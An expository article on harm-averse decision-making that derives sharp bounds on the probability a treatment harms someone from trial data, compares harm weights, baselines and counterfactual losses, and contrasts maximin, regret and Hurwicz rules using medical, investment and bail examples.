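# Choosing actions when the harm they do can only be bounded: worst-case and regret rules for harm-averse decisions

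## Harm as a comparison with what would have happened, and why experiments only bound it

Harm-averse decision rules for choosing between actions give more weight to harming someone than to failing to help them by the same amount. In medicine, the idea goes back to the maxim "first, do no harm". Statisticians and AI researchers have recently been building it into the objectives that algorithms maximise.

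A drug has harmed a patient if that patient would have done better without it, but nobody ever observes the same patient both with and without the drug. Researchers can use a randomised trial to estimate how often patients recover with and without the drug, but they cannot tell how many of the patients who died on it would otherwise have lived. The same trial results may therefore be consistent with widely different rates of harm. A cautious decision-maker can work out the full range of harm that the results allow, then choose an action that does acceptably across that range. Such rules draw on decision theory and causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect.

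### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so its recovery rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 also has a recovery rate of 0.8, but it cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that doctors cannot foresee.

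A trial of either treatment against no treatment would find that 50% of patients recover untreated and 80% recover treated. The success rate is m0 = 0.5 under the baseline action (here, no treatment) and m1 = 0.8 under treatment, so the treatment effect is t = m1 - m0 = 0.3. These figures are the same for both treatments, but Richens and colleagues argue that doctors would still prefer treatment 1, because it kills nobody who would have lived without it.

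Structural causal models make "would have lived without it" precise. Such a model consists of observed variables, hidden random causes, and an equation for each observed variable that computes its value from its direct causes. All the randomness comes from the hidden causes, so once their values are fixed, the equations determine every observed variable.

The model for treatment 2 needs two hidden traits. A patient is robust to the disease with probability 0.5 and, independently, allergic to the treatment with probability 0.2. In the outcome equation, an untreated patient recovers exactly when they are robust, and a treated patient recovers exactly when they are not allergic.

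An intervention in such a model replaces the equation that normally determines the action with a fixed value. Randomisation does the same in the real world, since a coin flip replaces the doctor's judgement. Interventional data are the resulting outcome frequencies, here 0.5 and 0.8. To answer a counterfactual question, we hold one patient's hidden traits fixed and solve the equations twice, once for each action. For example, a patient who is both robust and allergic dies if treated and lives if not.

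The two solutions are the patient's potential outcomes, Y(1) under treatment and Y(0) under the baseline, with 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. Every patient has both, but we observe only one for each trial participant. The four possible pairs define four response types: saved by treatment, harmed by it, well either way, or ill either way. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) calls these groups principal strata and describes the treatment as useful, harmful, harmless or useless for them, respectively. Epidemiologists have used a version of this split since a 1986 paper by Greenland and Robins. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* lists that paper's types as doomed, causative, preventive and immune.

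### Defining harm

Philosophers have a standard definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Richens and colleagues turn this into a quantity. Let U be a number measuring how well off a person is. Suppose she received the treatment and ended up with some outcome. The harm is the expected amount by which her U under the baseline action would have exceeded the U she actually got, with zero entered wherever it would not have exceeded it. The benefit is the mirror image. Averaging over outcomes gives the harm and benefit to expect before acting:

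expected harm = E[max(0, U under baseline - U under treatment)]

expected benefit = E[max(0, U under treatment - U under baseline)]

This definition requires a baseline, just as a treatment effect requires a control group. The baseline might be no treatment, a placebo or standard care, and the harm of an action can depend on which one is chosen.

If only survival counts, U is Y, and expected harm reduces to the harm probability e, the probability that Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0 for the same person. Under treatment 1 this is true of nobody, so e = 0. Under treatment 2 it is true of patients who are both robust and allergic, so e = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls e the "fraction negatively affected", while *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses the older term "harm rate".

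Harm and benefit have a fixed relation to the treatment effect. For any number d, max(0, d) - max(0, -d) = d. Put d equal to a person's gain in utility from treatment, average over everyone, and the result is an identity that Richens and colleagues prove as their first theorem:

treatment effect = expected benefit - expected harm

Treatment 1 has benefit 0.3 and harm 0, while treatment 2 has benefit 0.4 and harm 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both. A decision-maker who maximises expected utility considers only this difference, and so will accept any amount of extra harm that comes with an equal amount of extra benefit. A harm-averse decision-maker gives harm additional weight, so the amount of harm, e, matters separately from the difference, t.

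Some statisticians reject this starting point. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, defend an "interventionist" definition, on which a treatment is harmful when it lowers average utility. A trial can settle whether it does. Neither of the two treatments above is harmful on this definition, so the definition does not distinguish between them.

### Three models for one trial

Suppose now that a trial has produced the figures 50% and 80%, and nobody knows how the treatment works. The table gives three sets of shares that fit these figures.

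| Response type | Treated | Untreated | No-harm model | 10% model | 20% model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saved by treatment | well | ill | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Harmed by treatment | ill | well | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Well either way | well | well | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Ill either way | ill | ill | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Recovery rate, treated | | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Recovery rate, untreated | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

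The no-harm model is treatment 1 and the 10% model is treatment 2. The 20% model is a variant of treatment 2 in which the allergy strikes only robust patients, perhaps because one gene is responsible for both traits. The allergic patients, who make up 20% of the total, would then all have recovered if left alone. The whole table can be produced by keeping the proportions of robust and allergic patients fixed and changing only the overlap between them. If the allergy strikes only patients who are not robust, it kills nobody who would have lived, and the shares are those of the no-harm model. If the two traits are independent, harm is 0.1.

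That overlap is an instance of the coupling, the statistical term for the joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0). Experimental data identify the two separate distributions, or margins, but not the dependence between the two potential outcomes (Deja, 2026, *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation*).

The models disagree more sharply about whether the treatment is to blame when a treated patient dies. In the no-harm model, it is certainly not to blame. In the 10% model, the chance that it is to blame is one half, because half of the 20% of patients who die on treatment would have lived without it. In the 20% model, the treatment is to blame for every such death. The trial figures are consistent with all three models.

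### Deriving the bounds

How far can harm range while the trial figures stay as they are? Write s, e, w and i for the shares who are saved, harmed, well either way and ill either way. The treated patients who recover are the saved and the well-either-way, and the untreated patients who recover are the harmed and the well-either-way. So:

s + w = m1

e + w = m0

s + e + w + i = 1

Four unknowns and three equations leave one number free. Taking e as that number and solving for the rest:

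w = m0 - e

s = m1 - m0 + e

i = 1 - m1 - e

None of the shares can be negative, and each of them therefore puts a limit on e. The limits are e ≥ 0 from the harmed share itself, e ≤ m0 from w, e ≥ m0 - m1 from s, and e ≤ 1 - m1 from i. Together they give the sharp bounds:

L = max(0, m0 - m1)

U = min(m0, 1 - m1)

Anyone the treatment harms would be well without it and ill with it. The number harmed therefore can't exceed the number who would be well without treatment or the number who would be ill with it, which gives the upper bound. The lower bound exceeds zero only when the treatment does worse on average than the baseline. In that case, the number harmed must be at least the net number of recoveries lost. In the running example, L = max(0, -0.3) = 0 and U = min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2.

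The bounds L and U are sharp, meaning that the same information allows no tighter ones, because every value from L to U belongs to some model that fits. For any e in that range, the equations above give non-negative values for the other three shares, and all four shares sum to one. A single hidden cause can then assign each person a response type with those probabilities, and the outcome equation can give the result for that type under the action the person receives. This is a complete structural causal model, and it reproduces m0 and m1 exactly. In the example, the no-harm model is at L and the 20% model is at U.

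The recovery rates in the two arms don't determine how many patients the treatment harms. In the no-harm model, treatment saves 30 of 100 patients, 50 are well either way, and 20 are ill either way. If we swap the treated outcomes of one patient who is well either way and one who is ill either way, leaving their untreated outcomes alone, the first is now well only if untreated and the second is well only if treated. This adds one harmed patient and one saved patient without changing the number of recoveries in either arm. Ten such swaps give the 10% model. After twenty, no patients who are ill either way remain to swap, so harm is at its maximum of 20 in 100.

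Richens and colleagues use a shift of this type in their proofs. Given a baseline and two other actions whose possible utilities overlap, they construct environments that have identical outcome statistics but differ in which of the two actions is more harmful. An objective computed from outcome statistics alone ranks the actions the same way in all of them, so in at least one it favours needless harm.

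Whichever treatment does better, the width of the interval, U - L, is the smallest of the four numbers m0, 1 - m0, m1 and 1 - m1, so it can never exceed one half. It reaches one half in Kallus's example of an online experiment where half of the users shown the old version of a page click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker, making half of all users worse off. If each user's two potential outcomes were independent coin flips, the harmed share would be a quarter. The interval shrinks to a single point when the outcome in one arm is certain. For example, if nobody survives untreated, the treatment cannot harm anybody. Kallus proves more generally that data identify the share harmed by a switch from one action to another only if, in practically every group that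 the analyst can tell apart and whose action the switch changes, the outcome under one of the two actions does not vary.

Most real cases are far from that. Deja cites a vaccine example from Mueller and colleagues in which, according to experimental data, the vaccine would save between 20% and 57% of older patients and between 10% and 55% of younger ones. Because s = t + e, the harm interval is as wide as the benefit interval. The lower ends, 20% and 10%, are the treatment effects, so the vaccine might harm between 0% and 37% of older patients and between 0% and 45% of younger ones.

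### Where the bounds come from

The inequalities are much older than their use for harm. George Boole gave essentially the same bounds in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935 as limits on the probability that two events both happen when only their separate probabilities are known. If those probabilities are a and b, the joint probability lies between max(0, a + b - 1) and min(a, b). Substituting a = m0 for "well under the baseline" and b = 1 - m1 for "ill under treatment" gives L and U.

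Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), brought the bounds into the theory of structural causal models. They bounded the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient for an effect, called the saved share above. They treated the unknown shares as variables in a linear programme, with the data as constraints, and found the largest and smallest values that the constraints permit. The bounds are sharp because the optimisation covers every possible joint distribution. With experimental data alone, the saved share lies between max(0, m1 - m0) and min(m1, 1 - m0), and swapping treatment and baseline in these expressions gives L and U.

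Kallus studied harm itself, proved that the bounds stay sharp when the analyst computes them separately for each observable group and averages the results, and gave methods for estimating them from finite samples. For outcomes on a scale, such as months of survival, the corresponding bounds are called Makarov bounds. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to separate the harm a treatment does directly from the harm it does through side effects.

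### Why a larger trial does not help

In most statistical problems the cure for uncertainty is more data. Here it works on only part of the uncertainty.

In the running example, a treated participant recovers with probability 0.8 and an untreated one with probability 0.5 under all three models. Any particular set of trial results therefore has the same probability under all three, however many people the trial enrolls. An analyst who starts out thinking the no-harm model twice as likely as the 20% model will still think so after the trial. In Kallus's formal description, the process that generates the data takes a person's full record, with both potential outcomes, and drops one of them. Many different populations become indistinguishable after that step, and collecting data on more people does not recover the dropped outcomes.

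Sampling error is a separate source of uncertainty, and it shrinks as the trial grows. With 100 patients in the treatment arm and 80 recoveries, a 95% confidence interval for m1 runs from about 72% to 88%, which puts the upper bound on harm anywhere from 12% to 28%. With 10,000 patients and the same recovery rate, the upper bound is 20%, plus or minus 0.8 percentage points. The ends of the interval are then known almost exactly, but the true harm probability can still be anywhere between 0 and 20%. An honest report of such a trial includes both kinds of uncertainty, so Kallus puts confidence intervals around the bounds instead of giving a single estimate of harm.

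Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, illustrate the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty numerically. They trained a neural network to take a dataset on two yes/no variables and return the range of values that a causal or counterfactual probability could have. The average width of the range was 0.70 with 10 observations, 0.67 with 100 and 0.63 with 400. A slower sampling method gave an average width of 0.92 with 10 observations and also reached 0.63 with 400. The data were observational, so these widths are not comparable with those above. Bellot and Dhir also prove that as the dataset grows, the uncertainty that remains comes entirely from models that fit the data equally well.

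For a recurring complaint such as headache, a doctor can give the same patient one drug this week and the other the next. But the outcomes come from two different episodes, and treating them as the two potential outcomes of one episode assumes that the patient would respond the same way each time. For a fatal disease, a doctor cannot run even this comparison. Splitting patients into finer groups by age or medical history narrows the interval, as does adding records of what patients choose for themselves, but neither usually reduces it to a single value. Yan and colleagues point out that the analyst is still comparing two averages within each group.

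Analysts can also assume that the treatment harms no one, an assumption known as monotonicity. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* does so because its treatment, telecare for older people, aims to improve well-being. In the running example, monotonicity selects the no-harm model. The assumption may well be reasonable for telecare, but for a drug with occasional severe reactions it would take for granted what is in dispute, and recovery rates of 50% and 80% could not disprove it.

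An agent that learns by acting faces the same limit. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent which performs well on a suitably broad set of prediction tasks, in an environment it can fully observe, must have learned an approximate model of what each action leads to, which is knowledge of the margins. But even an exact model, or perfect performance on every task, does not in general determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. For that, the agent would need to know the hidden causes and how they link the outcomes of different actions.

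## Stating the objective: the baseline action, the harm weight and the loss

A decision-maker who knew the harm probability e exactly would still have to choose an objective. This requires a baseline action to measure harm against, a harm weight that sets how much worse it is to harm someone than to fail to help them, and a utility or loss function that combines the two.

### Putting a price on harm

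Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from ordinary utility. If U is a person's utility after an action and h is the harm the action did them, the harm-penalised utility is

V = U - w × h

where w is the harm weight (they write it as λ). At w = 0 this is ordinary utility. A decision-maker with a positive w is harm-averse, and one with a negative w would give up some utility in order to cause more harm.

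The treatment effect equals expected benefit minus expected harm, so subtracting a further w times the expected harm gives

gain over the baseline = expected benefit - (1 + w) × expected harm

At w = 2, one unit of harm cancels three units of benefit. When only survival counts, expected harm is e and expected benefit is t + e, and the gain becomes

t + e - (1 + w) × e = t - w × e

Treatment 1 has t = 0.3 and e = 0, so it scores 0.3 for any w. Treatment 2 has the same t but e = 0.1, so it scores 0.1 at w = 2 and falls below no treatment when w exceeds 3.

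Any positive weight ranks treatment 1 above treatment 2. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Such an action cannot maximise V when w is positive, because the alternative scores higher.

The decision-maker chooses w, and a treatment must then save 1 + w patients to make up for each one it harms. How much a given weight changes the decision depends on how much harm there is to avoid. Richens and colleagues took a published dose-response model for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, and measured harm against a dose of zero. The dose with the largest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day, and even a weight of 100 lowered the best dose only to 17.3 mg. Expected harm at 19.3 mg is only about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an average improvement of about 10.4 points. Harm also rises steeply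 near that dose, so a somewhat lower dose removes 90% of it and gives up only 2% of the improvement. These figures assume that the random terms in the model would take the same values for a given patient at every dose. Trials cannot check this, and a different assumption about how the terms are related across doses would give a different amount of harm.

### Gains and losses by response type

For each of the four response types, Ben-Michael and colleagues write down how much better or worse it is to treat a person than to leave them untreated. A useful treatment gains u_g, a harmful one loses u_l, and every treatment costs c. The last column of the table gives the corresponding gains in harm-penalised utility when treatment is free.

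| Response type | Treatment is | Gain from treating | Gain in V, no cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saved by treatment | useful | u_g - c | 1 |
| Harmed by treatment | harmful | -u_l - c | -(1 + w) |
| Well either way | harmless | -c | 0 |
| Ill either way | useless | -c | 0 |

The saved share is t + e and the harmed share is e, so the average gain from treating is u_g × (t + e) - u_l × e - c. Set c to zero and divide by u_g, which changes the units but not the decision:

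t - (u_l/u_g - 1) × e

This is t - w × e again, with 1 + w equal to u_l/u_g, the ratio of the loss from a harmful treatment to the gain from a useful one. The two proposals therefore agree for a costless yes/no treatment. A loss ratio of 2 is a harm weight of 1, which is easy to trip over when comparing papers. Ben-Michael and colleagues try ratios from 0.5 to 2 in their medical application, so their weights run from -0.5 to 1. (They also give a version that caps the harm rate instead of pricing harm.)

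The agreement no longer holds once treatment has a cost. The table subtracts c once for each treated person, whatever their type. But suppose c represents discomfort, which lowers the patient's own utility. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the discomfort harms everyone whom the treatment does not save, so the harm weight applies to it. Say treatment 1 causes discomfort a tenth as bad as death, and w = 2. The table gives a gain of 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2. Harm-penalised utility gives 0.3 × 0.9 for the patients it saves, minus 3 × 0.7 × 0.1 for the rest, which is 0.06. Harm-penalised utility seems right for side effects, and the table's calculation for a bill that the hospital pays.

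### Choosing the baseline

The baseline action always scores zero harm, because its harm is computed by comparing each person's outcome under the baseline with that same outcome, and the two are identical in every causal model. Richens and colleagues stress that this is not a moral endorsement, since an action is trivially no worse than itself, just as a drug has zero effect compared with itself. The zero score still gives the baseline an advantage, because a harm-averse rule deducts points from other actions but never from the baseline.

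The advantage can be large enough to change the decision. Richens and colleagues model the two treatments with three independent traits: robustness to the disease, resistance to treatment 1 and allergy to treatment 2. The next table gives their model's harm probabilities and the highest-scoring action for each baseline. The score is the recovery rate minus twice the harm probability.

| Baseline | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 | Best action at w = 2 |
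| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Treatment 1 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 | Treatment 1 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | Treatment 2 |

If treatment 2 is already standard care and current practice is the baseline, a harm-averse rule keeps it, even though it kills one patient in ten who would have lived with no treatment. Switching to treatment 1 would leave the recovery rate at 80% but change which patients recover. Out of a hundred patients, sixteen who would have recovered under standard care would die, and sixteen others would live. The rule keeps treatment 2 because it gives those deaths more weight than the lives saved.

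Richens and colleagues offer no general method for picking the baseline, and argue that it depends on the question. A doctor who withholds a treatment that the guidelines require has harmed the patient, because the natural comparison is with giving that treatment. A bystander with no duty of care who does nothing has only failed to help, because the comparison is with doing nothing. If the guidelines recommend treatment 2 and a patient dies of the allergic reaction, taking the guidelines as the baseline would make the harm zero. Richens and colleagues instead use no treatment as the baseline, because the question is what the drug did to the patient. Choosing a baseline therefore requires a judgement about what the person was owed or what the inquiry is for, which data cannot supply.

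The baseline can also be a policy, such as a hospital's current rule for deciding whom to treat. A new policy can then harm only the patients whose treatment it changes, either by withdrawing a treatment or by giving one.

Other papers try to avoid choosing a baseline in advance. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm for pairs of actions, and counts a person as harmed when the action that does better on average does worse for them. This definition can compare a treatment with no treatment, but it can't compare treatments 1 and 2 with each other, because they have the same average. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern compare an outcome with the best that any available action would have achieved for that person, up to a limit. Richens and colleagues object that treatment 1 then counts as harmful, because some patients who die on it would have survived on treatment 2,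 even though it leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would.

Changing the baseline partway through a series of decisions can send a doctor round in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud construct an example with three options for latent tuberculosis:

- With no treatment, one patient in six dies and the rest keep the latent infection.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects, and half develop extensively drug-resistant disease.
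- With weak antibiotics, one in six is cured without side effects, and the rest develop a less resistant strain, which is better than the extensively resistant one but worse than latent infection.

Suppose a doctor adopts a new option whenever it helps at least as many patients as it harms, compared with the current one. The doctor switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics, because at least half of patients do better on them, and then from strong to weak antibiotics for the same reason. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment, so the doctor switches back to no treatment. This cycle depends on changing the baseline at each step. If the baseline is fixed, harm-penalised utility gives each action a single number, so the ranking cannot cycle. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026)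 proves that preferences based on such a utility satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility when stated over all of a person's potential outcomes.

The table of gains and losses gives only the difference between treating and not treating, so we must also choose which of the two scores zero. This choice makes no difference if e is known, but if e is unknown it can reverse a decision based on worst cases, as an appendix by Ben-Michael and colleagues implies. In the running example, e lies between 0 and 0.2, and we let w = 2. If not treating is fixed at zero, treating scores between -0.1 and 0.3, so not treating has the better worst case. If treating is fixed at zero, not treating scores between -0.3 and 0.1, so treating has the better worst case. The convention of measuring gains from the baseline therefore favours the baseline a second time.

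### Harm aversion and risk aversion

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion, as Richens and colleagues show with an example about money. Alice has invested $80, and her return follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can do one of three things: multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give back her $80. The baseline is to leave the investment alone (K = 1).

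An assistant that maximises expected return chooses K = 20, which returns $2,000 on average. If Alice would have lost $100, she loses $2,000 instead.

A risk-averse assistant of the kind found in portfolio theory maximises the average return minus v times its variance. The variance of Alice's return is 10,000, and the trade leaves it unchanged. The scores are:

multiply by K: 100K - 10,000K² × v

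make the trade: 110 - 10,000 × v

cancel: 80

For a given v, the best multiple is K = 1/(200v), capped at 20, and it scores 1/(4v) when it is below the cap. The trade beats cancelling only if v is below 0.003 and beats the best multiple only if v is above about 0.0032, so this assistant never makes the trade. As v rises, the assistant cuts the multiple from 20 to 1.6, and at v = 0.003125 it cancels the investment. Cancelling costs Alice $20 on average, when she could have had $10 for certain.

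The risk-averse assistant ranks the trade above leaving the investment alone, but never ranks it first. This is because the penalty covers all the variance in Alice's return, including the market risk she took on herself. Once v is high enough to stop the assistant from gambling with her money, the assistant values removing that market risk more than the $10.

A harm-averse assistant subtracts w times the expected harm. The trade does no harm, since Alice ends up $10 richer in every case. Cancelling has an expected harm of about $51, because she misses out whenever the investment would have returned more than $80. Cancelling therefore scores below the trade at every positive weight. Multiplying by K > 1 harms her only when the return is negative, and the expected harm is $8.33 × (K - 1), or about $158 at K = 20. Multiplying by 20 therefore scores 2,000 - 158w, while the trade scores 110,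 so the trade scores higher once w exceeds about 11.9.

Below that weight, the harm-averse assistant multiplies the investment by 20. It would do so at w = 2, despite a 16% chance that the return is negative and Alice loses 20 times what she would have lost otherwise. Harm aversion keeps an assistant from sacrificing Alice's returns to remove risks that were already there, but it does not rule out a gamble with a large enough average gain. Protecting against such gambles requires adding a penalty on risk or using a much higher harm weight.

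### When data can settle the expected loss

Alice's assistant knew how her return would respond to each action. A doctor with trial results does not know e, so any objective that depends on e is uncertain too. Some objectives refer to what would have happened under another action but do not depend on e, and Koch and Imai (2026) prove exactly which ones in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*.

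A counterfactual loss assigns a number to each combination of an action and a full set of potential outcomes, with lower numbers better. For two actions, it is additive if one can write it as

loss = f(action, Y(0)) + g(action, Y(1)) + k(Y(0), Y(1))

With more actions there is one such term for each potential outcome. The theorem assumes that the action in the data is as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics, and that each action has some chance of occurring. Under these assumptions, the data identify the difference in expected loss between every pair of policies if and only if the loss is additive. The term k may combine the potential outcomes in any way, because it does not depend on the action and so cancels when two policies are compared. Identifying the expected loss of every policy, and not only the differences, requires a loss without k.

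One direction of the proof is short. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the averages of f and g each involve only one potential outcome, whose distribution a trial reveals. For the other direction, recall the swap that turns one patient who is well either way and one who is ill either way into one saved and one harmed. The data look the same afterwards, so the swap cannot change any comparison that they identify. For a yes/no action and outcome, this gives a simple test. For each response type, take the loss if treated minus the loss if untreated. The loss is additive exactly when

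saved + harmed = well either way + ill either way

The two losses below each count a death as 1. The first, a two-option version of a loss that Koch and Imai use, adds r whenever the doctor treats somebody who would have recovered anyway. The second adds the harm penalty, w, whenever the treatment kills somebody who would have lived without it.

| Loss if treated minus loss if untreated | Unnecessary-treatment loss | Harm-penalised loss |
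| --- | --- | --- |
| Saved by treatment | -1 | -1 |
| Harmed by treatment | 1 + r | 1 + w |
| Well either way | r | 0 |
| Ill either way | 0 | 0 |
| Saved + harmed | r | w |
| Well either way + ill either way | r | 0 |

The first loss passes the test. In the running example its expected value is 0.2 + 0.5r with treatment and 0.5 without, so the doctor should treat if r is below 0.6, whichever compatible model is true. The second loss fails for any nonzero w because its expected value with treatment, 0.2 + w × e, depends on the model. At w = 2 this is 0.2 in the no-harm model, 0.4 in the 10% model and 0.6 in the 20% model, compared with 0.5 without treatment. Both losses penalise a harmful treatment more than a useless one, but the first does so only by adding the same penalty r for treating patients who are well either way. A doctor who cares specifically about harm may not want to do that.

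Koch and Imai prove that, when there are only two actions, every additive loss ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary loss based only on the action and the observed outcome. For example, the penalty r for unnecessary treatment has the same effect as a bonus of r for recovering without treatment. So for a choice between treating and not treating, trial data cannot fully evaluate a preference that is truly about harm.

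With three or more actions, an additive loss can express preferences that ordinary losses cannot. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release an arrestee, release them under supervision or detain them until trial. In their numerical illustration, 40% of arrestees would commit no crime if released, 45% would commit none under supervision, and detention prevents all crime. The loss is 1 for a crime, 0.03 for supervision and 0.3 for detention, so detention has the lowest expected loss. An additive loss can also include a penalty r for detaining someone, counted once for each milder option that would have prevented a crime, and a penalty of r/10 for supervising someone who would have committed no crime if released. The best decision changes from detention to supervision when r passes about 0.35, and to release when it passes 0.5. This calculation uses only the 40% and 45% figures, so it doesn't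 depend on how much the two groups overlap. No ordinary loss gives the same ranking in every population, because turning the penalty for needless detention into a bonus for release would also shift the comparison between release and supervision.

If the judge also wants an extra penalty for releasing a person who offends but would not have offended under supervision, the loss depends on two potential outcomes of the same person and is no longer additive. However, Koch and Imai show that if a stricter option never does worse than a milder one for anybody, every loss for a yes/no outcome is additive. For a single treatment, this condition is monotonicity, which makes e zero and the harm weight irrelevant.

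When a loss fails the test, the data from a particular trial may still be enough to choose an action without a robust method, because the theorem concerns what data can identify in every possible population. If t is at least w × U, treatment is at least as good as the baseline in every compatible model, and if t is below w × L, treatment is worse in every one. In the running example, the gain from treatment at w = 1 lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so a doctor with that weight can treat without knowing e. Above w = 1.5, the compatible models disagree about whether to treat.

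## Choosing a decision criterion when harm is known only as an interval

At a harm weight of 2, the gain from treatment in the running example, t - w × e, can be anything from -0.1 to 0.3. In general it can take any value from a to b, where

a = t - w × U

b = t - w × L

The hard cases are those with a below zero and b above it, where the compatible models disagree about whether to treat.

The choice is hard only when the treatment has the higher success rate. If the treatment does worse on average, t is negative and L = -t, so even its best case, b = (1 + w) × t, is negative. If it does better on average, L = 0 and b = t.

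In a hard case, the doctor needs a criterion for weighing the models against each other.

### Four rules

Maximin, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, ranks actions by their worst cases. Not treating has zero gain over the baseline in every model, and treating has a gain of a at worst. The doctor therefore treats only if a is at least 0.

A doctor could also measure losses against a policy of always treating. Treating then loses nothing, and not treating loses the gain that treatment would have brought, which is at most b. To minimize the worst-case loss, the doctor treats if b is at least 0.

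Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each action with the best action in the same model. When a is negative and b is positive, the largest regret from not treating is b, the most the patient could have gained, and the largest regret from treating is -a, the most the patient could lose. The doctor treats if -a is no larger than b, which means the midpoint of the interval, (a + b)/2, is at least 0.

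The fourth rule also uses regret, but lets the doctor treat with probability p. In a model with a positive gain, the doctor misses a share 1 - p of it, at most (1 - p) × b. In a model with a negative gain, the doctor incurs a share p of the loss, at most p × (-a). Raising p shrinks the first quantity and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

(1 - p) × b = p × (-a), which gives p = b/(b - a)

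The worst-case regret is then -a × b/(b - a). Cui (2021) points out in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* that this is lower than the worst-case regret of either treating everyone or treating no one.

In the running example, b is 0.3 at every weight and a is 0.3 - 0.2w. Treatment stops being the maximin choice when w exceeds 1.5, and it stops being the minimax-regret choice without randomization when w exceeds 3. With randomization, the minimax-regret probability of treatment is 1.5/w for any w above 1.5.

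| Harm weight | Gain lies between | Maximin on gain | Regret, no coin | Regret, with coin | Loss against always treating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 and 0.3 | Treat | Treat | Treat all | Treat |
| 2 | -0.1 and 0.3 | Don't treat | Treat | Treat 75% | Treat |
| 4 | -0.5 and 0.3 | Don't treat | Don't treat | Treat 37.5% | Treat |
| 10 | -1.7 and 0.3 | Don't treat | Don't treat | Treat 15% | Treat |

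At w = 4, the worst-case regret is 0.5 if the doctor treats everyone and 0.3 if the doctor treats no one. Treating with probability 0.375 lowers it to about 0.19.

Without the coin, each rule gives the same decisions as assuming that one compatible model is true. A doctor using maximin decides as if the 20% model were true, one using regret as if the 10% model were true, and one using the comparison with always treating as if the no-harm model were true. Under this last rule, harm aversion has no effect. Since b = t for any treatment that does better on average, the doctor treats whenever the success rate goes up, just as with a harm weight of zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove this for costless treatments.

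D'Adamo (2022), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity*, unifies such rules under the Hurwicz criterion. The decision-maker picks an optimism index α between 0 and 1 and treats if α × b + (1 - α) × a is at least 0. Setting α to 0 gives maximin on gain, 1/2 gives minimax regret without randomization, and 1 gives the comparison with always treating. In the running example, treatment requires an α of at least 0.25 at w = 2 and 0.625 at w = 4. Cui suggests letting each patient choose α, since patients may reasonably differ in how they feel about the uncertainty.

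A Bayesian would put a probability distribution on e and treat if t is at least w times the average of e. If a doctor thinks every value from 0 to 0.2 is equally likely, the average is 0.1, so the doctor treats for w up to 3. But, as explained earlier, no trial can correct this distribution. Higbee (2023), in *Policy Learning with New Treatments*, makes the same objection to using Bayesian methods for untried treatments, because the prior still has a substantial influence in large samples.

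### How the reference policy changes the answer

Maximin on gain compares every action with the baseline. A decision-maker could instead maximise worst-case utility directly, but, as noted earlier, the decision can then depend on which action is assigned zero utility. In an appendix, Ben-Michael and colleagues work through two ways of assigning utilities to untreated patients, which reproduce two of the rules above. The first assigns every untreated patient a utility of 0 and gives the same rule as maximin on gain.

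In the second, the doctor gets credit for sparing a patient the treatment would have harmed and a penalty for not treating a patient it would have saved. At w = 2 these are +3 and -1. Treating must still be 3 worse than not treating for the patient it harms and 1 better for the patient it saves, so it scores 0 for both. Only the score for not treating is now uncertain. It equals minus the gain, which is -b at worst. Maximin therefore recommends treatment whenever b is at least 0, as in the comparison with always treating.

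The second way of scoring adds the same amount to both actions within each model, but the amount differs between models. At w = 2, it is -0.3 in the no-harm model and +0.1 in the 20% model. This changes which model is the worst case for each action, which can change the maximin choice. Regret does not change, because it is the difference between two actions' scores within the same model, so the added amount cancels.

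This choice matters less under harm-penalised utility as Richens and colleagues define it. Not treating is the baseline, so it does no harm and scores its recovery rate, 0.5, in every model. Treating scores 0.8 - w × e, which is 0.8 - 0.2w at worst. This worst score falls below 0.5 when w exceeds 1.5, the same threshold as for maximin on gain. D'Adamo shows that maximin on total welfare and maximin on gain always lead to the same decision when the data determine average welfare under the baseline.

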